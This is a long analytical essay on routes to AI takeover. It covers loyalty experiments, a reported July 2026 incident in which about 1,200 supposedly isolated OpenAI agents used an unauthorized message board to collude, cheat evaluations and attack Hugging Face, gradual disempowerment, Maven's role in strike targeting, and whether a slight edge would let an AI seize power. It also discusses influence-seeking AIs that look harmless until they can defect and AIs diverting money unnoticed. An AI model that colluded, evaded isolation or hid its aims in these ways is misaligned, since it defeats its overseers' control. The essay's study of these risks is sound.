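Loyalty is less predictable. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) put models in a simulated world where each had to earn credits to keep running. GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted shutdown in return for 10,000 credits for another instance if the prompt called that instance its "continuation", but almost never if an otherwise identical description called it a "fork". Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every model, related or not, but less so to one that spent its spare credits on video games. Perrault and Wilder warn that framing strongly affects how current models behave. Their results count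 against assuming that instances with identical weights will share a cause.

The best evidence that AIs can conspire comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, in which agents coordinated an attack over several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents in tests of their hacking ability. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. According to passages from its report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate through an unauthorized message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined the attack.

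SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that investigators estimated 90 percent of the agents active on the board when the attack began took part in it. Agents dropped out when they finished their test or ran out of tokens, so the group's membership changed while the group kept going. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety group that took part in the investigation, agents had been using such boards in training since May.

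This makes premise 4 much easier to believe. Nobody had told the agents to organize, and their developer had tried to keep them apart. But they had a common interest from the start, because they were all trying to pass similar tests. Some seemed to give up their own chance of success to help the group, but Perrault and Wilder point out that these agents may have either cared about the group or calculated that helping served their own goals. Agents that helped for the second reason might stop when their interests diverged, and they would have far more to disagree about in a takeover than in a test.

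*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) found that agents from the GPT-5.4 family left their half of a calculation in a common store in 48 of 50 trials, without being asked, and read another agent's entry in all 50. According to the study, this doesn't show that they intended to coordinate. A supervisor could have trouble telling useful teamwork from the beginnings of a conspiracy.

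### Rival AIs and rival governments

If many companies and governments had human-level AI, one group's rebellious copies would face everyone else's AIs. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable reply to many horror stories. He argues that it fails if AIs everywhere side with each other against people, because only the total strength of each side would then matter.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that even together, the leading developers don't use most of the world's AI computing power, so no single developer seems close to having most of it. If copies of one company's AI revolted, they would start outnumbered, at least if the other AIs stayed loyal to their owners. But the remaining computers aren't all controlled by rivals, since some of their owners may rent them to the leading developers or use the same models.

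*For Your Eyes Only* found weaker coordination between different models, which also supports the idea of a balance. The Hugging Face attack is a reason not to rely on that balance, because two different models took part, with GPT-5.6 Sol accounting for about 5 percent of the activity. Both models came from the same company, though, and nobody has seen a comparable alliance between the AIs of competing companies.

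*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* estimates that the first developer's monopoly would last between six months and two years, and argues that nobody could probably put hundreds of millions of new workers to good use in that time. It gives the example of a manager at a commodity-trading firm who receives a million new staff and has to write their job descriptions. A thousand robots in a mine might be easy to manage, but a thousand office workers need careful organization to do things in the right order and stay out of each other's way. More capable AIs could solve this problem by supervising the others, but people would then know less about what the workers were doing.

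According to the post, Karnofsky also leaves out the rivalry between the United States and China. A government that feared losing the race might bomb or sabotage its rival's datacenters, or rush out its own AI with little attention to safety. Both sides would have reason to build research sites that have their own power supplies and can survive a missile strike. These sites would make good headquarters for rebellious AIs, which would not need to deceive anyone to get them. A bunker with no outside connections would also trap the AIs, so they would need their hosts to connect them to something. A government in an arms race would have strong reasons to connect them to its drones.

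## Power that people hand over

A government that connects an AI to its drones gives it an army, which it could not get by hiring people for odd jobs. The AI only has to be cheaper or faster than the officers who did the work before. This route works even on the strict reading, because the AI doesn't have to persuade, hack or invent when people do these things for it. A software company's sales staff persuade the customer, its engineers invent the product, and the customer's managers hand over the passwords.

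*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave this process its name. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described an earlier version in *What failure looks like* (2019), arguing that AI catastrophe probably won't look like a sudden seizure of power.

### How delegation could become permanent

The handover starts with ordinary purchasing decisions. A freight company lets software set its prices and routes because that costs less than a department of planners, and its rivals do the same or lose customers. Suppose two companies start out the same size, and the one that delegates grows 10 percent a year while the one that keeps people in charge grows 5 percent. After 20 years the first is two and a half times as large as the second. The second may still be profitable, but its share of the market shrinks every year.

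At first the competition will probably come from people using AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot use, considers what happens if people using AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well. Important work would then gradually become less like what people want, even while people were still doing part of it.

Christiano worries about the goals that people give these systems. Trial and error works well only when someone can quickly measure success. A police department can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes it prevented. Software told to reduce reported crimes could do so without persuading anyone, by closing reporting desks at night. Christiano expects people to notice such failures for a while and choose better measures. Eventually the repairs become too complicated for people to work out unaided,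 so they delegate those too.

Many of his other examples involve persuasion, such as companies that manipulate consumers and advisers who fool investors into thinking their money has had an effect. An AI that fits the strict reading could do none of this. Kulveit and colleagues' account of dependence is least affected by this limit, since it requires neither deception nor an AI that wants power.

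Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and these institutions also need people. They think we underrate the second reason because we have never seen a society whose institutions could do without people. The table shows how this dependence works.

| What institutions need from people | How people can use that need | What might replace people |
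|---|---|---|
| Labor | Striking or resigning | AI and robots |
| Taxes on wages | Refusing to pay, or moving away | Taxes on automated companies |
| Soldiers and police | Disobeying orders | Drones and automated surveillance |
| Officials' judgment | Objecting, delaying or leaking | AI that drafts and applies the rules |

A government that lives on oil revenue needs less tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could have a similar effect on every government. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one, so good institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. The comparison is also only partial, because even the richest oil state still needs human soldiers and police. No government has yet been able to do without human cooperation, so the theory is hard to test.

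Normally people can use one institution to correct another, as when voters get a law passed against a polluting company. Kulveit and colleagues think this remedy fails if people lose influence everywhere at once. Automated companies would have money to spend on politics, and a government that depended on their taxes would have reason to favor them. People might still be comfortable for a long time. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may get richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer get even what they need to live.

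The handover also becomes harder to reverse, because people who stop doing a job forget how to do it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgment as a bottleneck and keep finding ways around it, until people can still vote but nobody has the expertise or standing to challenge a decision. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated the world's work to 100 billion AI workers (about 12 for every living person), they have no other workforce to go back to, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to take the work back.

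Christiano thinks training could also give the workers a reason to stop people, by producing AIs that seek influence. Looking useful and harmless is a good way to gain influence, so such AIs could do well in training. They might behave well until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, then stop cooperating during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. He also describes a quieter outcome, in which military leaders give an order and find that the system ignores it.

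### Could people take the power back?

Legally, people would lose no power. Shareholders would still own the companies, voters would still choose the government, and they could still decide to tax the machines or switch them off.

However, legal authority can carry little real power. Bills in Britain still need the monarch's assent to become law, but the monarch has no real say in them. British kings lost their power to people who wanted it, not by signing whatever their advisers gave them. Parliament fought a war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after a foreign invasion that his own subjects had invited. The example is therefore a better fit for ambitious AIs than for a quiet drift of power to AIs that don't want anything.

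Tom Davidson, who also studies how AI could help a few people seize power, raises two other objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. The first is that handing decisions to AI could be very good for people if the AI is aligned, meaning it reliably does what they want. People are often selfish and incompetent, so an AI that makes better decisions on their behalf could give them more control in practice. The second is that society can respond to problems as they emerge. He guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or by an extreme concentration of human power.

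Davidson's first objection is convincing when the AI works for a particular person, but weaker when it works for an organization. For example, an AI in a tax office might meet the office's targets perfectly, but neither the minister nor the taxpayers would necessarily like the result.

Jedlička's second objection, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides toward catastrophe and hardly anyone resists. He argues that real people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so a trend toward delegation could stall or reverse. History supports this objection. The backlash against nuclear power, which badly held back the industry in many countries, shows that people can turn down a useful technology.

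Christiano expects some states to slow their adoption of AI and then fall behind economically and militarily. A country that gives up nuclear power can burn gas or import electricity, but one that gives up military AI may lose a war to a rival that keeps it. Resistance therefore seems most likely to work where a country can move more slowly than others without serious harm, or where its rivals agree to slow down too.

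### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people will hand over so much power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its economic effects to take decades. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Better motors would not have brought the gains much sooner, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently.

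Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to be especially careful with consequential decisions, trusting a system with major tasks only after it has done well on minor ones. They also expect poorly controlled AI to be "too error prone to make business sense". In their example of self-driving cars, Waymo was the most cautious of four well-known companies and became the leader in safety, while Cruise took more risks, lost its license and then shut down. They predict that more and more human work will consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it.

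This is a strong argument against handing power to AI that works badly, but a weaker one against handing it to AI that works well, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues. A system earns more responsibility by passing every test, and Christiano's influence-seeking AI would try hard to pass. Car crashes are also unusually easy to blame on a product. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast them with the harms of social media, whose cause researchers still dispute and which regulators have been slow to address. A gradual loss of influence would be much more like those harms.

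They also concede that requiring a person to approve every AI decision usually fails, because either the person approves decisions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, live monitoring and automatic cut-offs, like the circuit breakers that stock exchanges added after the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably contributed to a sudden plunge in prices. Those circuit breakers show that people can regain some control without giving up automation, and that few people propose giving it up.

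Slow adoption can still become extensive. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor say they can't see beyond the world they describe. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

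### What people have delegated by late 2026

The adoption figures mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Their essay cites an August 2024 study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. By December 2026, about a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, though more than 60 percent did in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent used it daily.

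The wider economy has not changed dramatically either. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagreed with them about AI's dangers but not about jobs. He noted that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

These surveys count users, and most users have handed over very little. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discusses a survey in which a majority of American doctors reported using AI, but that included software that types up their dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. A doctor who ignores a bad second opinion still has full authority over the diagnosis. A better measure of disempowerment would be how many important decisions nobody properly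 checks, and a company could have many of those while using AI in just one department.

### Targeting in the Iran war

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, but armed forces have delegated some of the most consequential work. The US military uses Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, to help choose targets. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours in the war on Iran, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is one every 86 seconds on average. If 20 officers had shared the checking around the clock, each target would have received about 29 minutes of one officer's attention, unless planners had approved some of the list beforehand.

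On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

AI's role in the strike is disputed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Bloomberg drew on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, who named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes. That is a weaker claim than Erfan's headline makes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general, said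 in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

Petraeus may well be right, but it matters what information that person had. An officer who approves a recommendation based on old photographs, with few colleagues left to question it, is close to the rubber stamp that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. People also bombed the wrong targets because of outdated maps long before Maven existed, so the case does not prove that human analysts would have spared the school.

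US Central Command responded by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports. The expansion may be sensible, since software could flag an old photograph that a tired analyst would miss, but it means that the military responded to a disastrous failure by delegating more to AI.

Better results don't seem to be why the military adopted AI either. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased during the system's early use in Somalia, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The increase alone doesn't show that AI was to blame, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017.

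### A threat from AI, or people harming themselves?

In Minab, people used Maven as a tool to kill other people. Nothing suggests that Maven had aims of its own, and its users could have switched it off that afternoon. People would also be responsible for the early stages of gradual disempowerment. If companies and governments compete their way into a world that none of them wanted, that is a human failure, much like an arms race.

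Handing over power would become a threat from AI once people could no longer reverse it, which is also when Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as existential. Human survival would then depend on what the AI systems did. If they pursued goals of their own, the result would be a takeover, even though they had seized nothing and had no special talent.

People can deal with an AI that is just a dangerous tool by making rules for one another, such as requiring power companies to keep enough trained staff to run the grid without AI. If the AI might have goals of its own, people also need to know what it will do when nobody can overrule it.

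An AI needs less capability to be handed power than to seize it by any means. It has to do a job well enough for a buyer to prefer it to a person, and different narrow systems could take over different jobs. But as long as robots can't do most physical work, people can still stop an institution by staying home from work.

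## Whether a small edge over the best human would be enough

A human-level AI gets most of its power from its numbers or from the people who put it to work. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI only a little better than the best human might need less help, as in their takeover story. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that small intellectual advantages can become large practical ones and compound very quickly.

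They also write that an AI "strongly superior to humans on one or two dimensions" might gain a decisive advantage. That depends on the dimension, since a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic but poses no threat.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect AI's edge to be small. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. They calculate that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike. Their claim about small edges is a fallback in case the large advantages never appear.

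An AI slightly better than the best human at most tasks would normally also be slightly better at persuasion, hacking and invention. To fit the weak reading, its edge must be in other work, such as planning, trading and management.

### Why IQ points are the wrong measure

People often express such an edge in IQ points, but an IQ score is a rank, so asking what an AI with an IQ of 300 or 3,000 could do has no clear meaning. Test designers set the average at 100 and spread the scores so that someone who scores 130 ranks above about 98 percent of people, and someone who scores 145 ranks above about 99.9 percent. If the same bell curve continued upward, one person in a billion would score 190 and one in 77 billion would score 200. The second figure is more than nine times the number of people alive, and a score of 300 would be a rank in a population far too large ever to exist. The scale also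 has no true zero, so someone who scores 150 isn't one and a half times as intelligent as someone who scores 100.

*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 LessWrong post, tries to extend the IQ scale anyway. Some test designers estimate how the chance of answering a given question correctly rises with ability. According to the post, that chance typically rises from 10 to 90 percent over about 50 IQ points, which multiplies the odds of success by 81. At that rate, a ten-point edge raises a 50 percent chance to about 71 percent, and an AI with a 100-point edge would almost always solve problems that its opponent solves about 1 percent of the time. The post concludes that an AI 100 points ahead could reliably beat people if it could choose where to compete, and that an AI with an IQ of 250 could probably take over the world.

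This is a sensible way to compare two puzzle solvers, because it uses the difference between their scores rather than their ranks. But good data end at about 145, and nobody has shown that wars or business rivalries follow the same curve as test questions. A commenter also objected that the shape of the curves depends partly on how people design the tests.

A better measure is how often the AI beats the best human opposition at the activity. Chess players use Elo ratings for this. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten times as many game points. A small edge, such as an expected score of 51 percent, corresponds to a lead of only about seven Elo points.

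### Chimpanzees and humans

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. Human brains are three or four times larger and somewhat differently wired, but they contain no special engineering module that explains how people got to the Moon. Our ancestors' brains grew a little at a time, yet the gap in ability eventually became huge.

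They infer that intelligence has at least one threshold where a small increase has a very different result, and they compare this to a nuclear reaction. If each neutron produces 0.99 new ones on average, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/23,000 of its starting value after a thousand generations, but if each produces 1.01, the number grows 21,000-fold.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, makes a similar point with other animals. A mouse has about 71 million neurons and a cat about 760 million, yet cats don't seem to have an elevenfold advantage in catching mice. Extra neurons seem to bring smaller and smaller gains in ability. But people, with 86 billion, have remade the planet and driven many species extinct, so diminishing returns to brainpower don't guarantee small consequences.

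But humans may owe their advantage to language rather than intelligence. *How Smart Are Humans?*, a speculative LessWrong post, supposes that people are only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates but have complex language, which lets each generation build on what the last one learned. This would explain the Moon landings just as well as a large gap in intelligence would. AI couldn't repeat the gain, because it already has language. The post predicts "AI geniuses, but not AI gods" in that case.

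A commenter replied that if sharing knowledge is the key, AI will have an even larger advantage, because a copy inherits everything the original knows, while a brilliant teacher can pass on only a fraction of their knowledge. The post's author agreed that unchecked AIs would still end up with most of the power on Earth, but thought they would be easier to control because people could stop the copies from interacting. That seems less reassuring now that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents have found a way to exchange messages.

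History is also a reason not to read too much into the comparison with chimpanzees. People with brains like ours spent most of the past 300,000 years as scattered foragers, so their brains alone did not quickly give them control of anything. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows what the human threshold was or how close AI is to another one. Size can't be the only factor. GPT-3 could not dominate anyone, even though it had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, a much bigger increase than the one from chimpanzee to human brains.

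### How far apart are ordinary people and geniuses?

Yudkowsky used to argue that the range of human intelligence is narrow. On his scale, the gap between the "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. An AI climbing this scale would pass from "village idiot" to Einstein almost at once, and its edge over the best human would stay small for only a very short time.

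In chess, by contrast, programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not play at world-champion level until 1997, as Katja Grace (2022) notes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk). About 2,000 Elo points separate the best human players from the worst, and rough guesses put the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random at 400 to 2,800 points. The human range is therefore a large part of the whole scale, at least in chess.

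Scott Alexander had found Yudkowsky's picture convincing and used it in *Superintelligence FAQ*. He reconsidered it in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), on his blog Slate Star Codex, after seeing Grace's data on chess and other fields. He went through several explanations:

- Grace's own is that harmful mutations make people's abilities vary. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design.
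- Brains may be badly suited to chess. Alexander imagines a child with a powerful computer that her parents have locked so that it only runs Minecraft. She builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, and it is hopelessly slow. This explanation fails for driving, which uses abilities that brains evolved to have, and where machines also lingered between the worst and best humans.
- A machine may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so that its average falls within the human range.
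- The human range may really be enormous. Whales vary more in absolute size than all other animals put together, and people may be to intelligence what whales are to size.

Alexander thought the last idea fitted the evidence very well, though he found it shocking. As a weak check, he compared brain volumes, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters in a sample of 46 men and from 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. The difference between the largest and smallest human brains in the sample was almost as big as the difference between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee brain.

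Yudkowsky has since conceded that AI took longer than he expected to get from the apparent level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but he did not withdraw his claim that there is a great deal of room above Einstein. AI can also cross a wide range of ability quickly. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates that nearly all people fall within a range equivalent to about a hundredfold difference in training computation, after allowing for better algorithms. At recent rates of growth, AI developers achieve an increase of that size in about two years.

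Geniuses don't rule the world, but if they are barely smarter than everyone else, that is little evidence about what a smarter AI could do. If they are far smarter and still don't rule, a small edge over them probably wouldn't be enough either.

### How a small edge adds up

Gwern gives several examples of a slight advantage bringing a large reward. An athlete can take the whole prize by winning a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company can benefit greatly from removing the last 1 or 2 percent of waste from its routes, because profits in the industry are only a few percent of revenue. Small improvements also multiply when a result depends on several stages, so someone who does 10 percent better at each of ten stages gets about 2.6 times the output.

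Gwern's main example is chess. In 2016 the program Komodo had a rating of 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of about 94 percent per game. If Komodo won 94 percent of games and drew none, it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. The arithmetic is right, but a lead of 476 points is more than a small edge, since it is nearly a quarter of the distance between the best and worst human players.

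A very small edge makes little difference in a short match. Suppose an AI has a 51 percent chance of winning each round of a contest. Its chance of winning most of the rounds is about 52 percent over five rounds, 58 percent over 101, and 74 percent over 1,001. It needs around 10,000 rounds to reach 98 percent.

This assumes that the AI can keep playing after a run of losses. Suppose instead that it bets one unit of money per round against an opponent with practically unlimited funds, and must stop when it has nothing left. If it wins each round with probability *p* and starts with *n* units, its chance of going broke is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ⁿ. The table gives its chance of never going broke.

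| Units at the start | Wins 51% of rounds | Wins 55% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 18% |
| 10 | 33% | 87% |
| 50 | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 98% | over 99.9% |

If the better player starts with ten units, an early run of bad luck will probably ruin it. With a hundred, it will probably survive, but it gains an average of only a fiftieth of a unit per round, so it needs about 5,000 rounds to double its money. An AI would have no reason to play them one at a time, since thousands of copies could trade or bid for contracts at once.

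The speed of the rounds matters just as much when the winner reinvests. Suppose an AI starts with a millionth of everyone else's wealth, and its wealth grows 1 percent more than theirs each round. It would catch up in about 1,400 years if a round lasts a year, and in less than four years if a round lasts a day. Nobody has found an investment that sustains such a lead as the investor grows, because rivals copy successful strategies and large trades move prices.

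A takeover also differs from a casino game because people can refuse to go on playing. If each round had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing a hostile plan, the AI would get through 10,001 rounds undetected only about 37 percent of the time. A patient AI would therefore prefer rounds that don't look hostile, such as ordinary business. A single decisive attack would avoid the long exposure, but even with a 51 percent chance of winning, the AI would risk losing everything 49 percent of the time.

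### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Spanish conquistadors to show that small advantages can be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo makes this argument most fully in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, written for AI Impacts in 2020. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later, he had taken the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro set out against the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, but by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

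Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons fully explain the conquests of Afonso, Cortés and Pizarro. Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo also doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He thinks the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had more practice. The Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for about a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. He concludes that an AI with slightly better technology and slightly more cunning than its opponents might take over. It could start as an adviser to one human faction and gradually become that faction's real ruler.

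The most common objection is that disease helped the conquistadors win. According to *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, part of a Macmillan history textbook, smallpox did as much as military resources and strategy to help Cortés take the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521. An epidemic had also reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killing their emperor and helping to start a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox killed Cortés's allies too, and that Afonso succeeded without any plague. The point about Afonso is fair, but he was taking ports rather than empires, and he had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro.

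The local allies seem an even bigger problem for the argument. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés made his final assault on Tenochtitlán with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so the Spaniards were about 1 percent of the army or less. The battle was largely a revolt by the Aztecs' neighbors and subjects, who had their own reasons to fight. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* explains that historians usually give several causes for the conquests, including Spanish daring, horses and firearms, divisions within the empires and local alliances.

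Kokotajlo argues that he didn't pick unusual successes, since all three men came from the same small region within a few decades. But bold expeditions from that region also failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom four eventually reached Mexico.

The conquistadors are a poor precedent for an AI with only ordinary skill at persuasion and invention. They gained their armies through diplomacy, and they had steel and gunpowder, which their American opponents could not make. But they show that a small group of newcomers can end up ruling a divided society by helping one side. The Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies once they no longer needed their help.

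### Why the cleverest people don't rule

Grace argues that individual intelligence was never the main source of human power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes this to millions of other people, who shared their discoveries and built the institutions he uses.

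Grace concludes that someone twice as clever as everyone else could buy a larger share of the technology that everyone has, but wouldn't get technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. She thinks that anyone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to make better weapons than such a project has confused one person with a whole society, and is wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

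Grace mentions an important exception in a footnote. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. The first AI to solve a 10 is only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it has surpassed all of humanity. The attack on HAWK was something like this, since Mythos Preview found a symmetry that the experts had missed. Her objection is therefore much weaker where one good idea is enough than for work that needs many workers, so a small edge in research is more dangerous than a small edge in most other fields.

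Within a society, intelligence seems to bring moderate rewards. Grace cites rough estimates that an American with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than an average person. Politicians are somewhat more intelligent than their voters, and Mensa, the society for people with very high IQs, does not have major influence in the world. She adds that many people who become famous through their intelligence, such as writers and comedians, do so by displaying it rather than by using it to make better decisions.

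Gwern interprets similar facts differently. People differ little in absolute terms (most can repeat between three and seven digits backward), but these differences help decide who gets rich and who does important research, and their effects accumulate over a lifetime. The two interpretations are compatible, because intelligence can improve many people's lives without giving any of them the control over everyone else that a takeover requires.

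Alexander Kruel, a blogger and longtime critic of AI risk arguments, goes further than Grace. He thinks people seldom win because of intelligence, and that luck and raw power decide most battles. In his view, saying that an AI would win because it is intelligent explains nothing. Scott Alexander once replied that Kruel was looking at trivial differences among people, and that an army led by a human would always beat an army led by a dog. That is surely true, but the gap between a human and a dog is large, and the question here is about a small edge. The reply also assumed that people are nearly identical, which Alexander later doubted.

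Another argument starts from how much exceptional people can already do. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, a 2025 LessWrong post, collects examples. Stephen Wiltshire drew New York in detail after a 20-minute helicopter flight. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers over the phone to surrender. The drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán kept his cartel going from prison. A commenter added that one person with one such skill changes little, but a single mind with all of them would have a much greater effect.

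Other commenters were unimpressed, and they had a point. Anyone with a camera can record a skyline, and nobody has gained power by doing so. Guzmán had suitcases of cash for bribes, and his brother ran the business. The robbers were probably surrounded, so surrendering was in their own interest. Combining skills should still help with plans that normally require several specialists, even if the AI were only slightly better than the best specialist in each field.

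### How much room there is above the best human

An AI can greatly outperform the best humans only at tasks where human performance leaves much room for improvement. Tic-tac-toe and predicting chaotic systems leave little. Grace adds fork design, since forks are perhaps 95 percent as good as they can be. She expects more room for improvement where people are limited by thinking time, or where they use clumsy methods, as in mental arithmetic.

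The blog Second Thoughts points out that computers beat people by an astronomical factor at multiplication but by much less at chess. The best chess programs easily defeat the best players, but they can't do a lifetime's work in a second. The blog attributes the smaller margin to the complex patterns in chess, which human brains handle fairly well. Running a company or a war seems more like chess than multiplication in this respect.

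In a contest, however, even a small edge over the best human may be enough, because the winner only has to be better than the loser. Grace agrees that AI could probably beat people in such contests, but she points out that the winner may gain nothing new. If both sides in a trial hire superhuman lawyers, for example, the verdicts may be much the same as before. But the winner of a takeover gains control, so her point is reassuring only to people whose own side has equally good AI.

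Grace guesses that most important tasks leave a lot of room for improvement beyond human performance, though she doesn't think this is obvious. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* also suggests that the danger rises steeply just above the human level, because a slightly better planner might easily get around obstacles that stop a person. Its example is that the best machine-learning engineers are far better than the average. The suggestion rests on intuition rather than measurement, and the best engineers' large advantage in skill hasn't enabled them to take over the world.

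### An edge over whom?

An AI slightly better than the best unaided human may be no better than a human with good tools. Grace notes that an AI artist would have worked much faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person with the image generators of 2022. She expects tools to help people most with large, slow decisions, where consulting a machine adds little time. But tools can't keep people competitive indefinitely. For some years, a human and a chess program together could beat either one alone, but according to Gwern, the human added nothing by 2018.

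Some skeptics expect AIs to specialize as people do, so that no single system is best at everything. They conclude that the important measure is how capable one AI is compared with all the others. Kokotajlo agrees that relative strength matters but finds this less reassuring. He thinks that even in a world full of AIs that people control, one that was better than the others, "but not that much better", might still take over. His view requires the leading AI to keep its lead long enough to use it. If rivals caught up with its developer within months, the AI would have far fewer chances to use its advantage than if the developer led by several years.

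The AI would also need money to stake. Grace points out that an AI will probably earn no wages, because its owners will sell its work and keep the proceeds. An AI trader that wins 51 percent of its trades would make its owner rich but have no money of its own. It could divert some of the profits, but stealing unnoticed usually requires hacking or skill at deceiving auditors. On the strict reading, it could accumulate money only if its owners let it control some.

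## Why the rate of invention matters

An AI could do without money or allies if it had a technology that nobody else had. Most obstacles to a takeover exist only at the present level of technology. Chip factories take years to build with today's machines, and an AI needs human hands because nobody has invented good enough robotic ones. An AI that invented quickly could remove such limits one after another while everyone else still faced them, whereas persuasion and hacking would only let it redirect what already exists.

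Much of the disagreement about AI takeover is therefore about how fast an AI could invent. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story depends on an AI doing decades of engineering in a very short time. Naam and Pinker think factories, materials and the need for human cooperation would slow it to a pace much closer to everyone else's. If all three agreed on the speed of invention, they would probably agree about much of the rest.

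### A ten-year lead

In a Twitter thread quoted in *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, Yudkowsky calls an AGI "powerful" if it can invent and deploy biotechnology at least ten years ahead of the human state of the art. His bar for "safely" aligning such an AI is very low, since it requires only that the chance of the AI killing more than a billion people be below 50 percent.

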